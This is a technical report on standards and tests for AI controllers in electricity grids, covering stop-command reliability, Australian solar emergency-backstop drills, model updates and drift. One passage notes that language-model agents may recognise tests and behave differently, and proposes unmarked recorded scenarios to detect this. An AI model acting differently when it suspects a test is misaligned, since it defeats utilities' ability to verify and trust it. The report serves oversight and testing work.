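| Stop during communication loss | Cuts the link before, during and after the command | Reaches the agreed state without further orders |
| Truthful state | Disables the equipment secretly, then orders a stop | Reports the failure |
| Quality of the fallback | Runs the fallback on a simulated plant for several days | Voltage or power stays within limits |

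The standard should define the correct response that a test checks for, rather than leaving it to the vendor's declaration. Otherwise one battery site could treat a second stop command as a harmless repeat, another could restart its 60-second ramp, and both could pass.

The load test needs to be severe, because a dispatcher might well want to stop an AI controller when the network is overloaded. During the 2019 event, a single faulty device connected two networks that should have stayed separate, and the resulting traffic used up all the capacity of the substation's main network.

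Communication loss includes loss of the time signal. In *IEC 61850 Interoperability Tests*, Falk (2022) writes that the most surprising result of a test requested by the Belgian grid operator Elia was that devices in Milan blocked protection. A battery site could similarly reject a stop command by mistake if the site's clock had drifted and the command's time stamp looked wrong. The tester should therefore cut the time signal separately from the data link.

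Another result from 2019 shows why reported state needs its own test. The organisers moved the master clock forward by an hour. Some of the clocks that passed the time on to other devices adjusted slowly but kept reporting high accuracy, so the devices that depended on them received no signal to look for a better source. A tester relying on those reports would have missed the error. For vendor A's batteries, the tester needs an independent meter and a way to jam the output at, say, 5 MW. A site would fail if it replied "stopped" because its software had finished the ramp while the meter still showed 5 MW.

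The fallback can be poor even if every message is correct. In the earlier example, the idle fallback pushed feeder 12 over its voltage limit, but a test that checked only the messages would have recorded a successful shutdown. Laboratories could test the fallback on a few standard feeders, but the utility would also have to test it on a model of its own network. Part 10-3 of IEC 61850 already separates functional tests of a whole system from conformance testing.

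Security also requires work outside these layers. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2022), a specification for testing secure messages, warns that passing its tests does not imply any particular level of security. A site can check certificates as the standard requires and still keep its private key in an unprotected file.

### How many successful stops are enough

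Suppose a stop fails at random once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is 0.999ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower need this chance to fall to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = about 2,995

The testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes two minutes, one for the ramp and one for the restart, the series takes about 100 hours, or just over four days. If one trial fails, the testers should find the cause before continuing, and they would then need about 4,740 trials in total with no second failure.

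Engineers can compare this with the *safety integrity levels* (SILs) in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. For a safety function that a plant needs no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. The table uses the upper limit of each range:

| Level | Fails less often than | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence | Time at two minutes each |
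|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Once in 10 demands | 29 | 1 hour |
| SIL 2 | Once in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| SIL 3 | Once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| SIL 4 | Once in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

Passing 3,000 trials would not earn a product SIL 3, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the hardware, for how engineers develop and check the software, and for independent assessment.

The standard's probability also includes faults that develop after installation and stay hidden until somebody needs the function. Suppose the stop path at a battery site develops such a fault once in 20 years on average, perhaps because a relay sticks. If staff test the path once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the chance that the path is broken at any given moment is about 0.5 / 20 = 2.5%. That meets only SIL 1, however well the product did in the laboratory. Monthly tests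 would reduce the chance to about 0.2%, within the range for SIL 2. A common interface would make monthly tests much cheaper, because one script could test every site in turn.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and, above all, that they resemble real demands. Software given the same inputs in the same state will usually do the same thing all 3,000 times, so repeating the first trial would teach the testers little. They need to vary the battery's output and stored energy, the network delay, the commands already in the queue and anything else that could affect the stop.

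Conformance tests also need enough trials under bad conditions. Suppose 5% of real stop commands come during network trouble, and the stop fails in one out of 20 of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400 stop commands. A laboratory with a perfect network could run 300,000 trials without seeing any of these failures. The share of stop commands sent during network trouble is probably higher than ordinary network statistics suggest, since people tend to stop a controller when something has already gone wrong.

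### Testing the interface and testing the AI

Testing an interface is manageable because it has a limited set of commands and states, and the standard can specify the right response to each. If each of the ten parameters in the stop command proposed earlier had three possible values, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A computer could check the replies to all of them in under a day at one per second, although testing physical stops would take much longer.

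The AI's decisions are far harder to test. Vendor A's model uses 40 inputs. Even if each could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and checking them all at 1,000 a second would take about 35 years. Real inputs have many more values, and past values matter too. Testers would also have to decide which answers were right, and there is no standard for that in battery scheduling. Engineers should still test the model on recorded days and difficult scenarios, but the results support a much narrower claim than a test of the stop command does.

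A certificate for the interface should therefore state plainly that it does not cover the quality of the AI's decisions. Otherwise buyers may take "certified AI controller" to mean that the controller is safe to leave in charge.

Some software, even without AI, can also detect when it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on full pollution controls only then. Large language models can sometimes recognise a test from artificial details, such as a substation with an implausible name, and may behave differently as a result. This is a realistic concern for vendor C's agent. It is much less of a concern for vendor B's controller, which works only with voltages and similar numbers, unless its maker deliberately programmed it to behave differently during tests.

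Tests of the stop path can mostly avoid the problem by leaving the AI out. The tester replaces vendor A's software with a simple program that keeps ordering full discharge and ignores every request to stop. If the site's own controller still blocks the orders and brings the batteries to zero power, the result does not depend on what the AI knows or how it behaves.

Tests of the agent's proposals have to run the agent itself, which might behave differently if it recognised a test. The utility could take recordings of ordinary evenings, with real names and the usual gaps in the data, and mix some of them unmarked into the agent's normal work. A dispatcher would have to know which proposals came from recordings, so that nobody switched a real feeder because of one. The utility could then compare these proposals with the ones the agent made on the original evenings. A consistent difference would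 be a reason to distrust the test results, whether the agent had recognised the recordings or the test setup had left out something that mattered.

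## Evidence from remote shut-off of rooftop solar

Australia has some experience of sending a stop command to thousands of solar products from rival makers at once. A laboratory test of one product cannot show whether thousands will respond together. In most of the country, new rooftop solar systems must cut their output when the grid operator orders it in an emergency, and the newer schemes use a common protocol for every brand. The inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current, need no AI, so if a command fails, the cause lies in the interface, the equipment or the installation rather than in a learned component.

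### Sunny days with too little demand

Rooftop solar reduces the demand left for large power stations. At noon on 4 October 2025, it met 61% of demand in the National Electricity Market, which covers Australia's eastern and southern states. That left a record low of 9,666 MW for all other generators, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025). In South Australia, demand for other generators fell to 2 MW on 31 August 2026, according to pv magazine's *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (2026).

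The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the electricity market and keeps the grid stable. Its *2024 minimum demand and emergency backstop* explains that some large generators have to stay on so that the grid can withstand a sudden fault, and that each has a minimum output. If three of these generators can't go below 100 MW each and only 250 MW of demand remains for them to meet, other sources have to produce 50 MW less. South Australia can usually send its surplus to neighbouring Victoria, but in November 2022 a line failure cut the state off for a week.

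The *emergency backstop* is a remote command to reduce solar output once other options have run out. Without it, networks can deliberately raise the voltage until inverters disconnect themselves, but doing this often may harm customers' equipment. As a last resort, networks can cut off whole feeders that are sending power back to the grid, along with every home on them.

### From the market operator to the roof

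The common protocol is CSIP-AUS (Common Smart Inverter Profile – Australia). It builds on IEEE 2030.5, a broad American standard for messages between utilities and home energy devices over the internet. As a *profile*, it selects some of that standard's options and fixes how everyone must use them. The network's server holds an export limit for each site. The inverter's software fetches the limit, applies it and sends back measurements. Each limit has a start time and a duration, such as 0 kW from 12:30 for two hours, and a default limit applies the rest of the time.

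An emergency order passes through several organisations, as AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) describes:

1. AEMO tells the transmission company to keep demand above a safe level.
2. The transmission company contacts the distribution networks.
3. Each distribution network sends out new limits from its server.
4. The inverter makers' servers receive the limits and relay them to their devices.
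5. The inverters reduce their output.

Some inverters connect directly to the network's server and skip the fourth step, but few customers seem to have them. For most other inverters, the common protocol ends at the maker's server, and the connection from there to the inverter uses the maker's own format.

### A different start in each state

| Date | Where | What began |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2020 | South Australia | Every new system needs a "relevant agent", a company that can shut it off remotely |
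| 14 February 2022 | Western Australia | The retailer Synergy controls small new systems, mostly through a proprietary interface |
| 6 February 2023 | Queensland | New systems of 10 kVA or more need a receiver for signals sent along the power lines |
| 1 July 2023 | South Australia | New systems start to move to CSIP-AUS |
| 1 October 2024 | Victoria | New and upgraded systems up to 200 kW must accept remote commands, mostly by CSIP-AUS |
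| 23 November 2026 | New South Wales | Staged start with CSIP-AUS, after a delay from mid-2026 |

Larger systems in Victoria had to comply from 25 October 2023, according to the Victorian Government.

A national test came after most of these mandates. The Australian National University launched a free testing and certification service for version 1.2 of CSIP-AUS in October 2025. In February 2026, 16 months after Victoria's mandate began, Wilson reported for the university that the service had run more than 13,000 tests by the time the inverter maker Solinteg became the first to earn full certification.

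New South Wales has had the longest to learn from other states. Under the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, installers must use approved equipment, register it and pass a capability test, which checks on site that the system can communicate with the network's server. They must cap exports at 1.5 kW for any system without internet, so the network can predict the maximum export from sites it cannot reach.

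### One afternoon in February 2024

South Australia first relied on the backstop on 14 March 2021, less than six months after its older scheme began. The scheme cut solar output by 14 MW, compared with 17 MW from direct control of larger solar systems and 40 MW from raising the voltage.

By 15 February 2024, the state's distribution company, SA Power Networks, had begun its move to CSIP-AUS. Two days after a transmission failure in Victoria, it ordered the newer systems to stop exporting. The sites in areas that offered the new scheme were generating 11.1 MW at the time. AEMO used customers' electricity meters to work out what happened to it:

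| What happened | MW |
|---|---|
| Site cut its exports to nearly zero | 4.1 |
| Site had lost contact and correctly fell back to its default limit | 0.8 |
| Customer used the power on site, which the command allows | 2.2 |
| Site had never passed the capability test | 2.0 |
| Site had passed the test but did not respond | 0.8 |
| Customer had chosen a fixed export limit, and the site exceeded it | 1.0 |
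| Customer had chosen a fixed export limit, and the site kept to it | 0.1 |

The figures add up to 11.0 MW because of rounding.

The network reduced output by 4.9 MW that afternoon, or 44% of the total. Among the 889 sites that had passed the capability test and were exporting enough to judge, 661 (74%) cut their exports and another 104 fell back correctly, which brings the share to 86%. All three percentages are accurate, but a control room that planned on 86% would have received about half the reduction it expected.

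"Off" is ambiguous even for a solar panel, as the 2.2 MW that customers used themselves shows. South Australia's newer scheme stops exports but lets a household keep running its own air conditioner on solar power, whereas Queensland's signal disconnects the inverter completely. CSIP-AUS can carry a "generation off" command too, but nobody had tested it at scale by mid-2025.

### Drills and their denominators

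| Event | Scheme | What the percentage covers | Responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, emergency | South Australia, older | Whole fleet | 30–40% |
| 22 August 2024, drill | South Australia, older | 39,899 sites exporting enough to judge | 49% |
| 22 August 2024, drill | South Australia, CSIP-AUS | 2,335 sites that had passed the capability test and were exporting | 76%, plus 12% in fallback |
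| 13 March 2025, drill | Western Australia | About 310 MW of controllable capacity | 67%, or 208 MW |

The Western Australian figures measure the systems' capacity, not the power they were producing. The 2022 figure probably overstates how well the older scheme worked, because the network was also raising the voltage, and some inverters may have responded to that instead.

The 27-point gap in the August 2024 drill overstates the benefit of the common protocol, CSIP-AUS, because the older scheme's 49% includes sites that installers never set up properly, while the newer scheme's 76% excludes them. SA Power Networks needed more than 20 months, until 2025, to get the pass rate for new systems above 80%. Even with an 80% pass rate, only about 61% of all sites on the newer scheme would have responded (0.80 × 0.76), or 70% with correct fallbacks. CSIP-AUS still looks better, but part of the gain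 comes from checking each installation, which the older scheme didn't do. The older scheme also sent each signal only once, so a site that missed it kept generating.

Under the older scheme, some agents got 80–90% of their systems to respond and others only 10–30%, and each company's results were broadly similar from one event to the next. Four manufacturers' systems were also slow, as 40–55% took one to three hours to respond and another 10–15% may have taken more than six. AEMO wants systems to respond within 60 minutes as a first target and eventually within about 15, because it normally has 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after a fault.

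AEMO combines these losses in an illustrative example. Of every 100 MW that the rules cover, owners have registered 93 MW with the network. Of that, 79 MW is under remote control rather than a fixed limit, and installers have set up 63 MW correctly. A command then removes 43 MW. Correct fallbacks add 6 MW to the reduction and fixed limits add another 10 MW, for a total of 59 MW. About two-fifths of the power remains, although no single loss looks disastrous.

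Turning systems back on went better. After the August 2024 drill, 95% of the CSIP-AUS sites that had responded were exporting again within an hour, and all of them were within a week. In the older scheme, 26 sites took more than a month to recover, and six had apparently not done so by May 2025.

South Australia now runs a drill every year, which shows which systems don't work. The average customer loses only about 1.5 kWh, according to SA Power Networks' *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?* The company expected its drill on 25 August 2026 to affect around 100,000 customers, according to pv magazine's *Australian grid operator announces curtailment drill for rooftop PV* (2026). The Victorian Government also requires drills, and Powercor's *Network testing to keep power safe and reliable* lists several between September and November 2026 for two of the state's networks.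 Response rates from these drills would be much stronger evidence about CSIP-AUS than results from 2,335 sites, but they do not seem to be public yet.

### What a Victorian network found

Four and a half months after Victoria's scheme began, SolarQuotes' *Problems With Victoria’s Emergency Backstop For Solar Drag On* described significant issues that still needed fixing. By June 2025, after nine months, networks reported that 70–80% of the required systems were on their servers, a level that other states had taken two to three years to reach. The energy regulator had approved the Victorian networks to spend A$43.45 million on the scheme.

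*VIC Emergency Backstop* (Chew, 2025) lists the problems from the point of view of AusNet, one of those networks. Installers left out export meters, entered the wrong settings or fitted sensors backwards. No message check would catch a reversed sensor. Suppose the panels produce 5 kW and the house uses 2 kW, so 3 kW flows to the grid. The reversed sensor reports 3 kW flowing *in*. When the network orders zero exports, the inverter does not reduce its output, because the sensor already shows no exports.

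Manufacturers first tested their products with SA Power Networks to get them listed for CSIP-AUS, then went through separate tests for individual networks. According to AEMO, manufacturers complained that networks interpreted the same standard differently, which made it hard to persuade head offices overseas to pay for improvements. Devices also behaved differently when there was no export meter or when the manufacturer's server lost contact with the equipment on site. Behaviour after lost contact matters most in a storm or bushfire, when a grid emergency and an internet failure may well coincide.

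Chew also warns that a software upgrade could introduce new faults, so a system that passed its capability test may later fail even if nobody has physically touched it. Because networks and manufacturers share support for devices, each can send an unhappy customer to the other.

Queensland has had similar problems with power-line signals, an older and more robust technology, which suggests that the internet is not the main cause. By May 2025, only about 71% of the systems that needed a receiver had one, and 26% of those worked as required at the first inspection. Repairs raised the figure for inspected sites to 59%. The inspectors had begun to focus on installers with poor records, so the true rate may have been somewhat higher, though probably not high enough to rely on.

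South Australia made more progress by letting solar retailers keep installing only if they meet a minimum pass rate, which the network company raises over time. After the company included fixed export limits in the pass rate, the share of sites that complied with their limits rose from 40% in February 2024 to 97% in June 2025. Customers could export up to 10 kW per phase instead of 1.5 kW if they accepted remote control, and 85–90% did.

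### A common protocol with separate brands

The Australian retailer AGL has complained that many manufacturers support only their own brand. New South Wales requires each inverter to use communication software approved for that specific model, so even when two inverters both follow CSIP-AUS, each maker's software may be unable to control the other's product. A household that adds a second brand may need a second set of software, and a retailer coordinating batteries and panels from ten makers may have to deal with ten companies.

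This is partly because the common protocol standardises what the network sends to the maker's software but leaves the link to the hardware private. ZECO Energy's Marshall software may help. In July 2026 it became the first communication software certified to control several devices at one site, according to the Australian National University. The certification does not mean it supports every brand.

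The lock-in also affects emergencies, because an inverter's owner depends on the manufacturer's server for as long as the inverter lasts. AEMO points out that manufacturers earn most of their money from selling devices, not from running servers, and that a manufacturer could leave the market or drop its platform. One Victorian network drafted an agreement requiring manufacturers to meet a set level of reliability, but found no regulation that would let it impose the terms.

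### Five seconds in Europe, two in the United States

European and American rules concentrate on the device. The EU's network code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, applies to new generators as small as 800 watts. Each generator must have an input port and stop producing power within five seconds of receiving an instruction through it. The code does not specify a protocol, and the local network operator may set requirements for the equipment that makes the port work remotely. Two countries can therefore have the same five-second rule but need incompatible equipment to send the instruction.

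In the United States, IEEE 1547 covers the connection of small generators to distribution networks. The 2018 edition requires a generator to stop supplying the grid within two seconds when the operator withdraws its permission to run. A generator must normally limit its power within 30 seconds of being ordered to. It also needs a communication interface that supports at least one of three protocols: IEEE 2030.5, DNP3 or SunSpec Modbus. A companion standard, IEEE 1547.1, sets out the tests. These rules are more specific than the European code, but a utility whose system uses DNP3 would still need a translator for an inverter that offers only Modbus.

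Both time limits start when the instruction reaches the device. Australia's longest delays seem to have arisen earlier, on the manufacturers' servers. An inverter could meet the European rule and still switch off three hours later than control room operators wanted. A device limit is easy to test and worth having, but it sets no deadline for the rest of the instruction's path.

### Lessons for AI controllers

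The delays on manufacturers' servers are a reason for the hypothetical utility to send stop commands to its batteries by a route that avoids vendor A's cloud, which could cause similar delays.

Another lesson is to test each site when it goes into service and to attach consequences to later drills. If a manufacturer's systems perform badly in a drill, Synergy, the Western Australian retailer, stops counting on any of that manufacturer's capacity until the fault is fixed. A utility could treat AI controllers the same way, letting vendor A's software use the full 300 MW only while its stop path keeps passing drills. That would give the vendor a commercial reason to maintain the stop path, much as higher export limits gave one to South Australian households.

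The low response rates themselves probably don't carry over to the hypothetical utility. Rooftop solar involves hundreds of thousands of cheap devices, many installers, and home internet connections that customers change without telling anyone. The utility has 15 battery sites and 40 voltage controllers, with its own engineers and perhaps its own communication network, so it should do far better than 76%.

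Shutting down AI controllers has to be more reliable than shutting off solar. Cutting solar output by 75 MW is still useful when the target is 100 MW, but if an AI is misbehaving on one feeder, stopping the controllers on the other 39 does nothing for that feeder. Even if each of vendor B's controllers stopped 99% of the time and failures were independent, the chance of all 40 stopping would be only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Failures in Australia also tended to cluster by company, so a fault in vendor B's software could leave many feeders under AI control at once.

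Solar is also the easier case because producing less power is nearly always the right response to the emergency the backstop exists for. An inverter can fall back to 1.5 kW without assessing the state of the grid. But Vendor B's fallback has to keep controlling voltage after the AI stops, and the Australian drills never tested a fallback of that kind.

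## Standardising components that learn and change

Rooftop inverters follow much the same rules for years unless their makers update the software. But a vendor might give its AI voltage controller a new model every three months. A committee writing a standard for such a controller has to describe a product that will change several times before the standard is published.

### Years for a standard, months for a model

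IEC (2010) published the second edition of part 7-4, which contains IEC 61850's logical nodes, seven years after the first. An amendment followed in 2020. Even rearranging the text without changing any nodes takes years. The roadmap for splitting part 7-4 into seven parts dates from December 2024, according to Digital Substation's *IEC 61850-7-4 Splits Into Seven Parts* (2026). The European draft of one new part, CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61850-7-40:2026* (2026), has a planned publication date of September 2027, 33 months after the roadmap.

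Safety standards can take even longer. The current software part of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) announced the first draft of a successor, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) went out for a vote more than two years later. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the complete new edition, about 17 years after the last.

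A large transformer often serves for 40 years or more, and the relay beside it for perhaps 15 to 20. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Models that control equipment probably change less often, but if vendor B retrains every three months, it will produce 40 models in ten years, which is how long it took to amend the second edition of part 7-4.

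### New versions, learning in operation and drift

A controller's behaviour can change in three ways, and a model hash reliably reveals only one of them:

| Change | Example | Does the hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Vendor B retrains on last summer's data | Yes |
| Learning in operation | The controller adjusts its own learned numbers every night | Every night, or never if the hash covers only the factory file |
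| Drift | Customers on feeder 12 install solar panels, and the model stays the same | No |

A controller that learns in operation changes the rule that determines its responses, whereas one that only has memory applies a fixed rule to past inputs. Vendor B's software responds to the past hour's voltage, but the same hour of voltage always produces the same response, so a tester can reproduce it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that learning in operation undermines earlier tests, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers checked.

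The same report divides drift into two kinds. In *data drift*, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because a replacement sensor has a different bias. In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and the right output has changed. Suppose staff connect feeder 12 to a weaker part of the network, so that each kvar of reactive power now changes the voltage by 0.020 V instead of 0.0125 V. If the AI absorbs 400 kvar to lower the voltage by 5 V, the voltage will instead fall by 8 V. The AI's inputs may have looked normal beforehand.

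### A stable shell around a changing model

The usual answer to the difference in pace is to standardise a *shell* around the model but not the model itself. The shell is conventional software and hardware, including the model's interface, identity check, log, output limits, stop path and fallback. 3GPP similarly left the algorithm out of its standard for mobile networks.

A well-built shell's guarantees hold even for models that haven't been trained yet. If the battery sites enforce a 200 MW cap, the cap works even when the AI outputs random numbers. A stop path that doesn't depend on the AI also works regardless of the AI's output. The shell can also prevent a model from loading if its hash is not on the utility's approved list, and record every change.

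Different parts of the shell's standard can be revised at different rates. Brunner, in *Edition 2025 of IEC 61850*, explains that an IEC technical specification can state requirements but has a shorter lifetime than a full standard, and suits subjects that may not be ready for one. A committee could put the stop command in a full standard and newer items, such as measures of drift, in a technical specification that it expects to revise.

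The shell cannot guarantee that the AI will make good decisions within the limits. TR 5469 cautions against simply tightening them, because a tightly limited AI ends up behaving like its limiter and the utility loses the benefit of having it. A fixed cap may also not be enough for equipment that responds with a delay, so the monitor described earlier has to predict how the equipment will respond.

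### Passing every test and harming the grid

Suppose a fault disconnects one of the transmission lines that supply the hypothetical utility. The utility's 40 feeders carry 8 MW each, or 320 MW in total, and the voltage they deliver to customers falls by 4%, from 120 V to 115.2 V, which is still above the permitted minimum of 114 V.

The fall helps the grid, because many appliances draw less power at a lower voltage. If the whole load behaved like simple heaters, whose power varies with the square of the voltage, demand would fall to:

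320 × 0.96² = about 295 MW

The remaining lines carry 25 MW less. But vendor B trained its AI to keep feeders close to 120 V, so within a minute it raises the voltage on all 40. Demand returns to 320 MW and the transmission voltage sags further. The AI then raises the feeder voltage again. On a badly strained network, this cycle can end in a voltage collapse and a blackout.

Meanwhile, every controller would pass the interface's conformance tests. Each one reports the right model version, stays within its limits, writes a complete log and would stop if the dispatcher thought to send the command.

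Ordinary tap changers can cause the same problem, and some utilities block them when the transmission voltage is low. Engineers could add that rule to vendor B's shell because they already know the hazard. But a learned controller may well create a new hazard, and engineers can't write a rule for it until someone notices it.

### What functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. According to TR 5469, established standards in this field do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report gives an example of a scheme that sorts AI by its role:

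| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a protective system | No |
| B | Used only to develop a protective system | No |
| C | Outside the protective system, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside it, with enough separation to prevent any effect | Possible |

The scheme also divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report came out in 2024. Deep-learning models mostly belong in class II or III. The class doesn't matter at level D, because the protection has to come from the separation.

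A vendor that places its controller at level D because a separate protective system stands behind it is often being too generous. In TR 5469, AI that changes how often a protective system has to act is an example of level C. Suppose a protective system fails once in 100 demands. With one demand a year, it fails about once a century. If the AI's decisions raise this to ten demands a year, it fails about once a decade, even though the protective system itself is unchanged. On this reading, vendor B's controller would be at level C, and the scheme would not let it learn in operation.

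TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's scope for part 1 includes conventional safety functions around AI-controlled systems, which are similar to the shell. All three parts seem to be unpublished. According to ISO/IEC, the project for part 1 dates from May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

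### Certificates that survive an update

If a certificate covers one exact model, every retraining invalidates it. Vendor B would then have to pay for new certification every three months or leave an outdated model in service, which could be the more dangerous choice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its product. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan generally need one.

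In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a similar approach for robots. They treat the certified baseline as a region of acceptable behaviour, not a single point, and measure how far the system has moved outside it. For models that keep learning, whose hashes change by design, they recommend comparing behaviour with limits that the certifier approved in advance.

A plan for vendor B's controller might allow retraining on newer data from the same sensors but exclude new inputs, a new objective, larger voltage steps and learning during operation. The certificate would cover the shell and the plan, and the utility would keep a list of approved model hashes. Each controller would be *pinned* to one hash, so it could not switch models by itself.

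But small changes can add up. Suppose the plan lets each model react up to 2% more strongly than the one before. After 20 updates over five years, the controller could react 49% more strongly than the one the laboratory tested (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), even though every update followed the plan. The plan should therefore require comparing each model with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor.

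### One update to vendor B's controller

Suppose vendor B wants to replace version 3.1 with version 3.2, which it has retrained because more customers now have solar panels. The shell software is unchanged. The update could proceed like this:

1. The utility checks the new file's hash and runs the model on recorded days, including every past incident.
2. For two weeks, version 3.2 runs in parallel on all 40 controllers in blocked mode, while version 3.1 stays in control.
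3. Version 3.2 takes over two feeders for a week, then ten, then all 40.
4. Version 3.1 keeps running in parallel for another month, so that it can take back control with an up-to-date internal state.

At one decision a minute, the parallel run produces 20,160 decisions per feeder, but these can't show how the new model responds to its own actions. If version 3.2 would have absorbed 600 kvar where version 3.1 absorbed 500, the voltage would have been 1.25 V lower, which might have changed its next decision. A model that repeatedly overshoots and corrects itself could look fine in the parallel run but swing the voltage once it took control. The staged release is meant to catch this while the new model controls two feeders instead of 40.

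Rollback should be automatic because the dispatcher may not notice a gradual decline. For example, a controller could return to version 3.1 if the voltage differed from its forecast by more than 1 V on average over ten minutes. If the forecast error were as large with version 3.1, the cause would probably be a change on the feeder, and the conventional fallback should take over.

The utility doesn't have to repeat every test:

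| Test | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message format and responses to commands | No | The shell is unchanged |
| Stop under heavy load | Yes | A larger model may use processor time that the stop needs |
| Stop during communication loss | No | The shell handles this without the model |
| Truthful reports of state | No | The reports rely on the meter |
| Fallback controller | Handover only | The new model may leave the inverter at an unfamiliar output |
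| Voltage control on recorded and simulated days | All of it | Retraining can change any decision |
| Interaction with vendor A's batteries | Yes | The new model may react at a different speed |

The 3,000 trials of the stop path also remain valid if the testers used a simple stand-in for the AI, except that they would not capture any effect of the AI's processor load on the stop path.

There is reason to repeat all the voltage tests even when vendor B only added data about solar panels. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one function. TR 5469 explains why this fails for learned models, where extra training data meant to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another. Eide and Holt would also add every confirmed failure to the next round of tests as a compulsory scenario.

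One design choice reduces the work considerably. In the earlier example, the monitor switched to the fallback at 123 V because a bad decision could raise the voltage by 0.5 V a second. If version 3.2 could raise it by 0.8 V a second, the threshold would have to fall to:

126 − 0.8 × (2 + 4) = 121.2 V

That is only 1.2 V above the target. But if the shell itself limits the inverter to changes of 40 kvar a second, the model can't raise the voltage by more than 0.5 V a second (40 × 0.0125), and the old threshold still applies.

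### Measuring drift on feeder 12

Unlike an update, drift has no date, so the utility has to measure it. One of the measures that Eide and Holt suggest is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount by which one set of readings would have to move to match another. For two equally large sets of readings of a single quantity, the utility can calculate it by sorting both sets, pairing the readings in order and averaging the absolute differences.

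Here are five noon readings of the power that feeder 12 draws from the grid, before and after customers installed more solar panels:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (MW) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Recent data (MW) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Difference (MW) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

distance = (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.7 MW

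Dividing by the standard deviation of the training data, here about 0.57 MW, gives a drift score of about 1.2 that can be compared across inputs with different units.

Five readings are far too few in practice. Two sets of five drawn from the same bell curve would differ by a score of about 0.7 on average, purely by chance. With 500 independent readings in each set, the figure would be below 0.1. The utility should also compare readings from the same time of year, since December readings will always look unusual beside a whole year's data.

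The score can miss new combinations of familiar values, as can the simple range check sketched for vendor A's batteries. It also does not detect concept drift. When feeder 12 moved to a weaker part of the network, only the gap between the forecast and the measured voltage would have revealed the change.

### Who sets the threshold

A standard could set one threshold for everyone, such as a drift score of 0.5. That would be simple but treat vendors very differently. Suppose each input independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. One of vendor B's controllers, with four inputs, would raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks, while vendor A's model, with 40 inputs, would do so in about 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Some of vendor A's inputs may also have little effect on its decisions, while a small shift in the price forecast could change every one.

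Vendor A knows best which inputs matter, but it has a commercial reason to choose a lenient threshold. The utility, which bears the damage, does not know how sensitive the model is.

The standard should fix the method for calculating drift, and each vendor should declare a threshold for each input and show test results at that level of drift. The utility would set a separate threshold for results, such as voltage error in volts, which it can check with its own meters. Input drift would then serve as an early warning, and poor results would trigger the fallback.

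Eide and Holt would act on a single bad reading only after a second observation or a check of its origin confirms it, so that one faulty sensor doesn't restrict a sound system. This would suit a grid if confirmation took minutes. When the surroundings change gradually, they would recertify the system or revise its permitted conditions without reducing its authority, which suits a grid less well. Recertification could take weeks, so a utility would be wise to narrow the controller's limits in the meantime.

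### Language-model agents

Much of this depends on having a model file to hash, pin and store. Vendor C's rented language model runs on another company's computers, so the utility can't check its hash or keep the old version for a rollback.

Model providers commonly offer both an alias, which always points to the newest version of a model, and a dated name, which points to a fixed version. If vendor C's agent uses the alias, its model could change overnight without anyone at the utility knowing. A dated version is safer, but the provider will eventually withdraw it. Even a fixed version can behave differently if the systems that run it change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses over the previous weeks.

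Vendor C can also alter the agent's proposals without changing the model version, by changing the agent's instructions, its available tools or the documents it searches. The utility should hash these parts separately. CISA and its partners advise buyers to find out where a vendor's models run and whether the product can work on site. They also want vendors that discover an AI can give improper advice to tell their customers. A contract could also require a month's notice before any change of model.

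The utility can check for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same 200 recorded faults every morning. Suppose it normally proposes an acceptable switching sequence for 190 of them. Random variation would typically change that score by about three, so a score of 187 would be little evidence of a change to the agent. A score of 176 would be a good reason to stop using the agent until vendor C explained the drop.

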